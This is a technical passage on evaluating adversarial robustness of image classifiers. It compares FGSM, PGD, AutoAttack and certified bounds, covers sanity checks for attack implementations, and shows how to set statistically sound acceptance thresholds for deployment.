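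The model trained at 16/255 is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, as happens with label leaking. When the attack is also at 16/255, its accuracy rises further, to 88.5%. Adversarial Interpolation was almost as accurate under PGD as under FGSM but lost nearly half of that accuracy under AutoAttack, so similar accuracy under FGSM and PGD doesn't rule out gradient masking.

#### How far the sample size limits these figures

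Gomes doesn't state how many images the accuracies are based on. Nearly all are multiples of 0.5 points, which fits a sample of 200. The results for SPSA, a black-box attack, are all whole points, which fits a sample of 100. The 5,000 samples the paper mentions are for its plots of gradient masking measures. With 200 images, the 95% Wilson intervals are quite wide.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
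| Undefended ResNet-18 (100 epochs) under FGSM, 43.0% | 36.3% to 49.9% |
| Stable FGSM-trained model under FGSM, 33.5% | 27.3% to 40.3% |
| Collapsed FGSM-trained model under FGSM, 73.0% | 66.5% to 78.7% |
| Stable FGSM-trained model under AutoAttack, 26.0% | 20.4% to 32.5% |
| Collapsed FGSM-trained model under AutoAttack, 0.0% | 0.0% to 1.9% |

The main contrasts are much too large to be sampling error, but the sample is too small to rank stable FGSM training against PGD training. Their accuracies of 26.0% and 27.5% are 52 and 55 correct images out of 200. The paper is an unpolished preprint with drafting notes still in the text, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same collapse, with high accuracy under FGSM and zero under PGD.

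### The case for FGSM

FGSM is still useful as a first screen, mainly because it is fast. It computes one gradient per image, while the PGD test used by Wong and colleagues computes up to 500. A developer can run FGSM on every version of a model, or after every training epoch, when anything stronger would take too long.

A low FGSM accuracy is enough to reject a model, because accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs kept 3.0% accuracy under FGSM, so no further attack is needed to reject it.

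FGSM even has an advantage over iterative attacks when the attacker has to compute perturbations on a model other than the target. Kurakin and colleagues took the images that fooled one Inception v3 model at a budget of 16 and tried them on another with the same architecture. Of the FGSM images, 56% fooled the second model, compared with 46% for iterative FGSM and 13% for iterative LLC.

Accuracy under FGSM can also track robustness closely. Gomes plots it against accuracy under AutoAttack and sees a clear correlation among models that don't mask their gradients, but doesn't give a coefficient. Calculated from the published table, the correlation is 0.996 for the 16 defended models that Gomes doesn't identify as masking, and their accuracy is between 6 and 12.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM. FGSM would have ranked these models in nearly the right order, and subtracting about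 8 points would have given a good estimate of the AutoAttack result. Adding the three undefended models lowers the correlation to 0.92, largely because of the ResNet-18, which has 43.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under AutoAttack.

Applying this pattern to a model that nobody has examined would be wrong. Gomes identified masking partly by a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks, including AutoAttack. Excluding models with large gaps leaves only those with small gaps, which makes a high correlation much more likely. To know whether a new model belongs with the 16, a tester needs results from the stronger attacks that FGSM was supposed to replace.

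The pattern is least reliable among the models with the highest accuracy under FGSM. For a model that keeps 73% under FGSM, subtracting 8 points predicts 65% under AutoAttack, but the collapsed model with that FGSM result got 0%. Four of the 25 models kept more than 70% under FGSM, and Gomes identifies all four as masking their gradients. AutoAttack reduced two of them to 0% and the other two to 39.0%. The most robust model in the comparison, with 61.5% under AutoAttack, ranked fifth under FGSM.

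## Checking an FGSM result with stronger attacks

Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM alone and give a long checklist of what to do instead. They also warn against following the checklist mechanically, because some useless defences would probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 didn't.

### Five stages and their cost

It makes sense to start with the attack that needs the least compute and stop once accuracy is unacceptably low, since further attacks can only lower the worst-case accuracy. The table gives the typical compute per image for each attack.

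| Stage | Gradient computations | Other forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. FGSM at five budgets | 1 | 5 |
| 2. PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3. AutoAttack | about 1,900 | at least 5,000 |
| 4. Gradient-free attack | 0 | 5,000 to over 100,000 |
| 4. Transferred attack | 0 on the tested model | 1 |
| 5. Attack designed for the defence | no fixed number | no fixed number |

These are upper limits, because an image that the model already misclassifies under one attack doesn't need another. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in *RobustBench*, the documentation of the benchmark's software. Their model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. One attack fooled it on 19 of them, so the next ran on only the remaining 27 and fooled it on one more. Accuracy under both attacks was 52%, compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack from another library.

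Attacking only the images that survived earlier attacks gives the right worst-case accuracy, but it doesn't give each attack's accuracy on the full set, which the sanity checks below require. A practical compromise is to run every attack on all of a few hundred randomly chosen images, and then run the survivors-only sequence on the whole test set.

The attacks also need to differ from one another. Carlini and colleagues note that the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats small FGSM steps, is nearly identical to PGD apart from PGD's random start, so running both adds little. They also advise against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known, because the model may have adapted specifically to that attack.

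### The PGD loop and its settings

PGD against an L∞ budget works as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the permitted set of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Bring any feature that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and clip to the valid input range.
5. Record whether the model is wrong at the new point, and return to step 2.

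In symbols, with P standing for step 4, each pass computes

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

The projection P has to measure distance from the original input. If the code measures it from the previous point instead, 100 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by 200/255, and the attack looks far stronger than it would within the budget. Checking the largest pixel difference between the original and altered images reveals this bug.

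The step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε, and preferably several times that, because a random start may put a feature at one edge of its range when the value that causes an error is at the other, 2ε away. With ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, eight steps are enough to cross the range, and any further steps can refine the result. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum (a term that carries over part of the previous move). Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest accuracy.

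**Number of steps.** For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that attacks with full access to the model usually converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though one model needed a million. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. This test is necessary but not sufficient, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off at a loss well below what a better attack reaches. Doubling the steps at that point changes nothing, so the tester should repeat the test with a different step size.

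**Restarts.** Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points have proved effective. A reasonable rule is to keep restarting until several restarts in a row find no new errors. In the earlier example, where each restart has a 30% chance of finding an error on each of 100 images, the first restart finds about 30 errors, the fifth about 7 new ones and the tenth about 1. The rule can still miss rare errors. If each restart has a 1% chance of finding an error on an image, there is a 37% chance that 100 restarts will all miss it.

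The choice of loss can matter more than the other choices. Across Croce and Hein's 43 models, average accuracy under PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a loss based on the gap between raw scores. Keeping cross-entropy and adjusting the step size automatically lowered the average only to 54.00%.

### What AutoAttack's four parts catch

AutoAttack fixes these settings in advance, so the tester has nothing to tune. Its version of PGD, APGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks progress at set iterations (22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-iteration run). It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step wasn't halved at that check. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far. This schedule lets the attack explore the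 permitted set with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

| Part | Settings | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 iterations, cross-entropy loss | A search that doesn't depend on a hand-picked step size |
| APGD-T | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes, DLR loss | Errors that cross-entropy misses on very confident models |
| FAB-T | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes | The smallest perturbation that causes an error |
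| Square | 5,000 queries, no gradients | Errors hidden by misleading gradients |

The DLR (Difference of Logits Ratio) loss deals with the vanishing gradients of confident models. In its untargeted form it is

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where the scores are the model's raw outputs. If they are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the model far more confident but leaves the loss at −0.5. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's comparison, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% accuracy and the full AutoAttack left 40.22%.

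The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four because it also uses the fourth-highest score. A two-class model, such as a typical loan classifier, therefore needs a different loss, for instance the difference between the two raw scores.

Croce and Hein ran each part separately on published defences. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under attack, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031.

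| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

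On the PGD-trained model, the three gradient-based parts agree to within half a point. On the others, at least one part fails badly. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB-T left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square found most of the errors. Over all the deterministic models, APGD-T was always less than 12 points behind the best part, whereas each of the other parts was at least 59 points behind on some model. If there is time to run only one of the four, it should be APGD-T.

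AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradients per image.

### Where standard AutoAttack is unreliable

Standard AutoAttack isn't suited to models that make random choices while classifying, so Croce and Hein adapted it in three ways. They averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and let Square accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. They also left out FAB-T, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that slight randomness can reverse the misclassification. With 100 iterations and two losses, the APGD runs alone need 4,000 gradients per image. On all nine randomised models, this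 version gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

Square was of little use against one randomised network, which kept 78.61% accuracy under Square but 48.81% under APGD-CE. This fits Carlini and colleagues' warning that gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomised models. A better check is to fix the random numbers and attack again. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is blocking it. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch how the success rate changes.

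Some models adapt to each input by running an optimisation at test time, such as a search for a "cleaned" version of the image, and classifying the result. The attack's gradient then has to pass through the whole search, because an attack that skips it targets a different model from the one in use. Croce and colleagues exclude these models from RobustBench, along with randomised models and those whose gradients are generally zero. They think such designs often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, except where a proof supports the robustness claim.

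AutoAttack may overestimate the accuracy of even an ordinary deterministic model if its developers tuned it against AutoAttack. Using a fixed set of attacks makes models easier to compare, but it also makes this tuning possible. RobustBench therefore accepts results from outside attacks and records the lowest known accuracy for each model. It especially invites these results when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. A flag is a good reason to investigate, but a result without one can still be too high.

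### Where the RobustBench leaderboards stand

The model list in the RobustBench software, whose newest entries date from 2024, has these leaders for L∞ budgets.

| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The website's full leaderboard also includes some models missing from the software. The top CIFAR-10 result in *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* was 65.87% in late 2020, so the record rose by about eight points in four years. These figures are themselves upper bounds, and small differences between them mean little. For example, the second ImageNet model, at 59.56%, would be six images behind the leader on the 5,000 images in the documentation's ImageNet example.

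The leaderboards help check whether a result is plausible. If a modest CIFAR-10 network appears to keep 80% accuracy at 8/255, a faulty test is much more likely than a new record. A plausible figure can still be wrong, as was the 73.0% that Gomes's collapsed network scored under FGSM.

### Gradient-free, transferred and custom attacks

AutoAttack includes one gradient-free attack, but its 5,000 queries may not be enough. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient-free attacks often take far more steps than gradient-based ones, sometimes over 100,000 queries. They recommend running at least one attack that uses the model's confidence scores, such as SPSA, and one that uses only the predicted label, such as the boundary attack. Label-only attacks are slower, but they still work if the model rounds or hides its scores.

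A transferred attack takes less computation when a suitable source model exists. For a defended network, an obvious source is the same network without the defence, since gradient attacks usually work well on it. Carlini and colleagues also suggest using a strong adversarially trained model as the source, and choosing altered images that the source misclassifies with high confidence, because those are more likely to transfer.

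The last stage is an attack designed for the particular defence, usually called an adaptive attack. The tester starts by asking why the existing attacks might fail and changes the attack accordingly. Suppose a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack that only raises the classification loss may produce images that fool the classifier and trigger the detector, which makes the defence look effective. The adapted attack maximises

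L(x', y) − λ·D(x')

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight it gets. The tester tries several values of λ and keeps any image that gets past both parts. If the attack is new, Carlini and colleagues advise trying it first on a model that is known to be insecure, since it is easy to design an attack that never works on anything.

Checking an FGSM result with stronger attacks takes more human time than computing time. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues took five times longer to rebuild the ICLR 2018 defences they examined than to attack them. A developer who releases the code and the trained model removes most of the rebuilding work.

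People disagree about how often a custom attack is necessary. Carlini and colleagues think an evaluation without one is of very limited use. Croce and colleagues argue that standard attacks can estimate robustness accurately in most cases, provided the benchmark excludes models that are randomised or adapt to their input. AutoAttack's record on the 49 deterministic models supports Croce and colleagues' view for conventional networks, although matching or beating an earlier evaluation doesn't prove that no errors remain. For a model with an unusual component meant to provide security, Carlini and colleagues' advice seems right, because nobody chose the standard settings with that component in mind.

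### Sanity checks

Some patterns of results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attacks work properly. Carlini and colleagues list several checks for these patterns that use only the attack results.

PGD should leave lower accuracy than FGSM at the same budget. If it doesn't, the PGD code or its settings are probably wrong. A common mistake is to use steps that add up to less than the budget. Ten steps of 0.5/255, for example, move a pixel by at most 5/255, while FGSM at 8/255 moves it by 8/255. A plot of the loss for one image against the number of steps should mostly rise, and a zigzag suggests that the steps are too large. It is normal for FGSM alone to succeed on a few images, because PGD can get stuck at a point where the loss is high but the model still classifies the image correctly. The worst-case figure should count these images as errors.

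Accuracy shouldn't rise with ε if the attack searches the whole permitted set, because a larger ε only adds to that set. FGSM accuracy can still rise without a bug, because its single step can overshoot. With PGD, a rise usually means that the tester didn't adjust the step size or number of steps for the larger ε. For example, ten steps of 2/255 can change a pixel by at most 20/255. That is enough to cross the whole range at ε = 8/255, which is 16/255 wide, but not at ε = 32/255, where the range is 64/255 wide and a random start may be too far from any misclassified input for the attack to reach one. Reusing successful perturbations from smaller budgets prevents the curve from rising and so hides this problem, so the tester should look at the raw PGD curve first.

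**An unlimited budget should bring accuracy to about zero.** With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 1, the permitted set contains every possible image, including some that the model assigns to another class. True robust accuracy is therefore zero, unless the model gives every input the same label. An attack that leaves 20% accuracy at this budget is missing errors that exist, and is probably missing them at 8/255 too. FGSM isn't suitable for this check because at ε = 1 it sets every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to 0 or 1, and the model may classify the resulting pattern correctly.

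Attacks with full access to the model should succeed more often than black-box attacks, because an attacker with full access can also do everything a black-box attacker can. If a gradient-free or transferred attack finds many errors that PGD missed, the gradients are probably misleading. The tester should examine those images individually, find out why PGD failed on them and fix the attack. The comparison should also include random noise, which should succeed less often than a gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.

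A small failure of this last check doesn't show that a defence is fake. In Croce and Hein's results, Square did better than both versions of APGD on eight of nine MNIST models and tied on the other. One of the eight had a proven accuracy of 93.32%, so its robustness was real. Square lowered its accuracy to 93.97% and APGD-T only to 94.88%, which means the gradient attacks were slightly too weak.

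Even if all four checks pass, PGD and a gradient-free attack may both be too weak and fail on the same images.

### The lower bound from proofs

Certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof, supplies the lower bound that no attack can:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

One simple method, interval bound propagation, replaces each feature with the interval of values the attacker could give it and computes bounds on the possible outputs. In the linear example from the first section, the score is 0.3 and the absolute weights sum to 6. With ε = 0.04, the score can't fall below 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06, so the model is provably right on that input. With ε = 0.1, the lowest score is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the method can't certify the input.

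The method computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer, and in a deep network the intervals become too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong anywhere. Exact verifiers exist, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially.

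In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained networks to be both robust and easy to verify. They report each network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 points |
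| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 points |

The network's true robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 is between 35.84% and 36.69%. AutoAttack therefore overstated this network's robustness by at most 0.85 points, which is recent evidence about its reliability. The same may not hold for other kinds of network, because training for verifiability probably also makes a network easier to attack well. The range applies only to the images tested. For the wider population, sampling error with 10,000 images adds nearly a point on either side, which is more than the width of the range.

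Proofs help much less with an ordinary adversarially trained network. The network that served as the teacher for the CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Melis and colleagues give its certified accuracy as roughly zero. They tested ten images, and the verifier could not prove any of them robust within 1,000 seconds. Even if the ten were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for certified accuracy would extend to 27.8%. The teacher may well be more robust than the verifiable network, and its clean accuracy is much higher (73.55% compared with 53.69%), but there is no useful lower bound on its robust accuracy.

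The two bounds also make a ranking certain when one network's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues retrained their method and a rival one under the same conditions. Their network had a certified accuracy of 65.20% and an accuracy of 68.38% under AutoAttack, while the rival's figures were 59.80% and 69.97%. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. At 8/255, a specialised architecture called SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, which is higher than the 36.69% that Melis and colleagues' network keeps under attack. SortNet is therefore more robust on the test set, and better attacks or proofs can't change that ranking.

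Randomised smoothing scales to larger models. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has a large enough share, a formula gives a distance within which the vote can't change. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that this takes about 2,000 forward passes per image. With an L2 budget of 0.14 on ImageNet, the answer could be certified as stable for 70.06% of images, but the certified accuracy, which also requires the answer to be correct, was only 56.08%.

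The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. A tester who attacks the network directly and certifies the smoothed version has bounds on two different models, so the bounds can't form a range. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that cuts the certification step to one forward pass. The substitute limits how often, on average over future inputs, it approves an answer that an attacker has changed. It gives no guarantee for any particular image, so the share of images it approves isn't a certified accuracy and can't serve as the lower bound.

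## Setting an acceptance threshold and deciding whether a model passes

Suppose a company will deploy an image classifier only if its true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at least 70%. If the classifier's accuracy under FGSM is 64%, it fails, because its true robust accuracy on those images can't be higher. If its accuracy under FGSM is 76%, it may still fail, because that figure is only an upper bound. Missing an FGSM threshold is therefore enough to reject a model, and a threshold can also flag a regression between versions, but meeting one isn't enough to accept a model.

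Only a lower bound on robust accuracy can prove that a model meets a floor. The verifiable CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues has a true robust accuracy between 65.08% and 68.39% at 2/255, so it meets a floor of 60% and misses one of 70%, but these bounds don't show whether it meets a floor of 67%. Most models have no useful lower bound, so acceptance usually rests on a weaker claim, such as "worst-case accuracy under these attacks is at least 70%". The written decision should use that wording instead of "70% robust".

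Even a weak claim of robustness needs attacks that could have succeeded. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence and running the same attack on it. If the attack finds no adversarial examples for that version, its failure on the real defence is not evidence of robustness. An acceptance procedure can require every attack to pass this test before its result counts.

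The floor also has to apply to worst-case accuracy, not to accuracy under each attack separately. Goodfellow warns that with many attacks, the highest error rate from any single attack can understate the true worst-case error by almost 100 percentage points.

### Forms of threshold

An acceptance threshold can apply to accuracy under attack or to how that accuracy compares with clean accuracy, and the choice can change which models pass. Suppose model C falls from 95% to 70% under attack and model D from 80% to 68%. A minimum of 69% accuracy under attack would pass only C, while a maximum drop of 15 percentage points would pass only D.

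| Form | Example rule | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor | At least 69% under attack | 70%, passes | 68%, fails |
| Maximum drop | At most 15 points lost | 25 points, fails | 12 points, passes |
| Retained share | At least 80% of clean accuracy | 73.7%, fails | 85%, passes |

Model C is more accurate than model D both with and without the attack, but it fails two of the three rules. Its developer could meet the maximum-drop rule with a worse version of the model, one whose clean accuracy fell to 84% while its accuracy under attack stayed at 70%, because the drop would then be only 14 points. A rule based on the drop or the retained share therefore also needs a minimum clean accuracy.

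An absolute floor is usually the better main rule because it limits how often the model is wrong under attack. A maximum drop makes sense when the question is how many errors an attacker can add to those the model already makes. Both rules can miss errors, since the measured drop is only a lower bound on the true drop.

### No worse than the previous version

Many teams compare a new model with the one it replaces. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, show that an average can hide new weaknesses. They compared seven published CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 test images at 8/255, using a 50-iteration version of APGD. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of all the test images were classified correctly under attack by the old model but not by the new one.

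In one of these updates, accuracy under attack rose from 58.45% to 59.35%. The new model got 126 images (6.30%) wrong that the old model had classified correctly, and it corrected 144 of the old model's errors. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.27, so the net gain of 18 images could easily be chance. The 126 new errors may still matter to users who relied on the old model for those inputs.

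A "no worse" rule therefore needs a margin. For this update, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the change in accuracy is about −0.45 percentage points. The new model passes a rule that allows a one-point loss but fails one that requires proof of no loss. A separate limit on the share of images that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong would address regressions that don't show up in average accuracy.

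The comparison also has to include accuracy under attack, because it can fall while clean accuracy rises. Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned the same new model with a method that discourages new errors on clean images. Its clean error fell to 6.77%, compared with 14.66% for the old model, but its error under attack rose to 66.10%. Their own method, which also penalises new errors under attack, kept the error under attack at 40.45% and reduced the newly lost images only slightly, from 6.30% to 6.00%.

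A large rise in accuracy under FGSM deserves as much attention as a fall. In the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, accuracy under FGSM doubled while accuracy under PGD fell to zero, so that update would have passed a rule that flags only falls in FGSM accuracy.

### The largest tolerable ε and expected functionality

Another way to set a threshold is to fix a minimum accuracy, τ, and measure how large ε can get before accuracy falls below it. The tool ROBY divides this range of ε by the whole range of plausible perturbations, so its result depends on what the tester considers plausible.

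McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, also take account of how accurate the model is within the tolerable range. They treat a model as useless once its accuracy falls below τ. If a(ε) is accuracy under attack at budget ε, the model's functionality is

f(ε) = a(ε) if a(ε) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Expected functionality is the average of f(ε), weighted by how likely each perturbation size is. If all sizes up to some large limit are equally likely, models can be compared using only the area under the accuracy curve up to the point where accuracy first drops below τ. McCoppin and colleagues call this area Expected Viable Performance.

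The table shows both measures for models A and B from the earlier accuracy curves, using linear interpolation between the tested budgets. The areas use accuracy as a fraction and ε in units of 1/255.

| Minimum accuracy τ | Largest ε, A | Largest ε, B | Area, A | Area, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.1/255 | 11.0/255 | 6.82 | 7.93 |
| 72% | 5.4/255 | 5.6/255 | 4.41 | 4.38 |
| 75% | 4.6/255 | 4.4/255 | 3.78 | 3.50 |

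Model B does better at τ = 60% and model A at τ = 75%. At 72%, B tolerates a slightly larger ε but A has a slightly larger area. McCoppin and colleagues found similar reversals among real CIFAR models under PGD with an L2 budget. When τ was above about 95%, the conventionally trained model had the largest area. Between 85% and 95%, a model trained on small perturbations did best, and below 85%, models trained on larger perturbations did best.

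The value of τ should therefore come from the application. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of a handwriting reader for sorting mail, where an error rate above 5% would cost more than the labour it saves, so τ is 95%. They also offer a default for a model with C classes:

τ = 1/C + 0.5 · √( (1/C)(1 − 1/C) )

This gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for 1,000. It only ensures that a model does noticeably better than guessing. A ten-class model that is wrong three times out of four would be useless for most purposes.

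Averaging accuracy over perturbation sizes suits natural disturbances such as noise or bad weather, which vary in strength. A deliberate attacker has no reason to use less than the full budget if it works better, so accuracy at the threat model's budget is more relevant to a security decision than the average.

Testing only a few budgets can inflate the area. McCoppin and colleagues suggest an approximation that sets accuracy to zero at the first tested budget where it falls below τ and draws a straight line down to that point. For model A at τ = 60%, the line runs from 63% at 8/255 to zero at 16/255, which raises the area from 6.82 to 8.67. They recommend closely spaced budgets, which are practical with FGSM because it takes little compute. With FGSM, the tester should first apply the earlier correction that stops the curve from rising with ε. Both measures are still upper bounds because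 the curve is one.

### A pass rule that allows for sampling error

Suppose the accuracy floor is 70% and the model classifies 72% of a random sample of images correctly under attack. Whether it passes depends on the sample size. A cautious rule presumes that the model fails unless the lower limit of a one-sided 95% Wilson interval is at least 70%. With 1,000 images the lower limit is 69.6%, so the test hasn't shown that the model meets the floor. With 2,000 images it is 70.3%, and the model passes.

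There is a shortcut that gives the same verdict. For a floor t and n images, the observed accuracy must be at least

t + 1.645 · √( t(1 − t) / n )

The tester can work out this number before running any attack. The table shows it for a floor of 70%, along with the chance that a model passes if its accuracy under the same attack is 73% in the wider population.

| Images | Correct answers needed | Observed accuracy needed | Chance of passing at 73% |
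|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 151 | 75.5% | 24% |
| 500 | 367 | 73.4% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 724 | 72.4% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 1,434 | 71.7% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 7,076 | 70.8% | over 99% |

A developer whose model is only slightly above the floor therefore needs a large test set, which sensibly encourages more testing. A rule that passed every model unless the upper limit was below 70% would encourage developers to test less. Under that rule, a model with 68% accuracy in the wider population would pass 59% of the time with 1,000 images and 84% of the time with 200.

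For a claim of 70% accuracy tested on 1,000 images, 724 or more correct answers is a pass and 676 or fewer is a clear fail. Anything in between is inconclusive, and the plan should specify in advance what to do in that case, for instance run one further test on a fixed number of new images. If the claim concerns only the images in the test set, no interval is necessary, and a result of 69.9% under any valid attack refutes it.

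*PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same presumption with a maximum drop in accuracy. Its null hypothesis is that the attack turns more than a share α of all examples from right to wrong. The model passes only if the p-value is at most ζ, which limits the chance of passing a model whose drop exceeds α. The paper sets α to 10% and ζ to 5% and uses 1,000 ImageNet images. Under its formula, a model passes if the attack flips at most 80 images from right to wrong. An exact binomial calculation would allow 84.

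If an attacker could tune the attack's settings, Liu and colleagues use the largest p-value across all combinations of settings, and they search for it with an optimisation method instead of trying each one. For a ResNet-50 under NES, a black-box attack with two such settings, the p-value was 0.029 at an L2 budget of 0.16, so the model passed, and 0.134 at 0.17, so it failed.

All these rules account for sampling error, but not for a weak attack. The guarantee in *PROSAC* applies only to the named attack, norm and budget, so "provably safe" in its subtitle is stronger than what the test can prove. In Gomes's comparison, FGSM lowered the collapsed network's accuracy only from 78% to 73%, while AutoAttack lowered it to zero. With FGSM as the attack, the *PROSAC* test would probably pass that network if the sample were large enough.

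### Repeated attempts

A 5% false-pass rate applies to one test. Suppose a developer trains a model whose accuracy under attack is exactly at the floor, fails the test, retrains and tries again on new images. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

After ten attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 40%. Repeated attempts have a much smaller effect for models well below the floor. A model with 68% accuracy has about a 0.2% chance of passing a 70% floor with 1,000 images, and five attempts raise that chance to about 0.8%.

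One remedy is to decide how many attempts to allow and divide the error rate among them. With five attempts at 1% each, the total false-pass rate is at most 5%. Each attempt then needs 734 correct answers out of 1,000 instead of 724. Alternatively, the developer can compare retrained models on a validation set and run the acceptance test only on the chosen one. Retraining is acceptable, since a new model may really be better, but reporting only the successful test hides how many attempts were made.

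Reusing the same test images usually makes the results of the attempts more similar, which reduces this kind of inflation. But a developer who sees which images failed can adjust the next model to them, and that model's score then no longer represents performance on new images. In contrast, repeating an attack on a single model and keeping the worst result for each image never helps the model pass, because extra restarts can only lower accuracy.

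### Where the value comes from

Setting the right floor requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) make this point about accuracy in general in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, using a melanoma detector as their example. They argue that the detector has to perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check of high-risk patients, but that a lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. When there is no existing procedure to compare against, the decision has to start from the possible harms.

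Human performance is an awkward standard for accuracy under attack. People can generally still classify the altered images correctly at the usual perturbation budgets, so every published CIFAR-10 model would probably fail a threshold set at human accuracy.

#### Consequences of error

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, treat risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. They compare an ordinary model that every attack fools with a robust model whose error rate is no higher on attacks than on ordinary inputs. If the ordinary model has 95% accuracy, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, before counting the extra training cost. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation gives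 a minimum of 86.3%.

A similar calculation can produce a floor for accuracy under attack. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 inputs are attacks, each successful attack does as much harm as ten ordinary errors, and the company can tolerate total harm equal to 80 ordinary errors per 1,000 inputs. A model with 95% clean accuracy makes 49.5 errors on the other 990 inputs, so the attacks can do harm equal to at most 30.5 errors. If all ten attacks succeeded, they would do as much harm as 100 errors. At most 30.5% of them can therefore succeed, and the floor is 69.5%.

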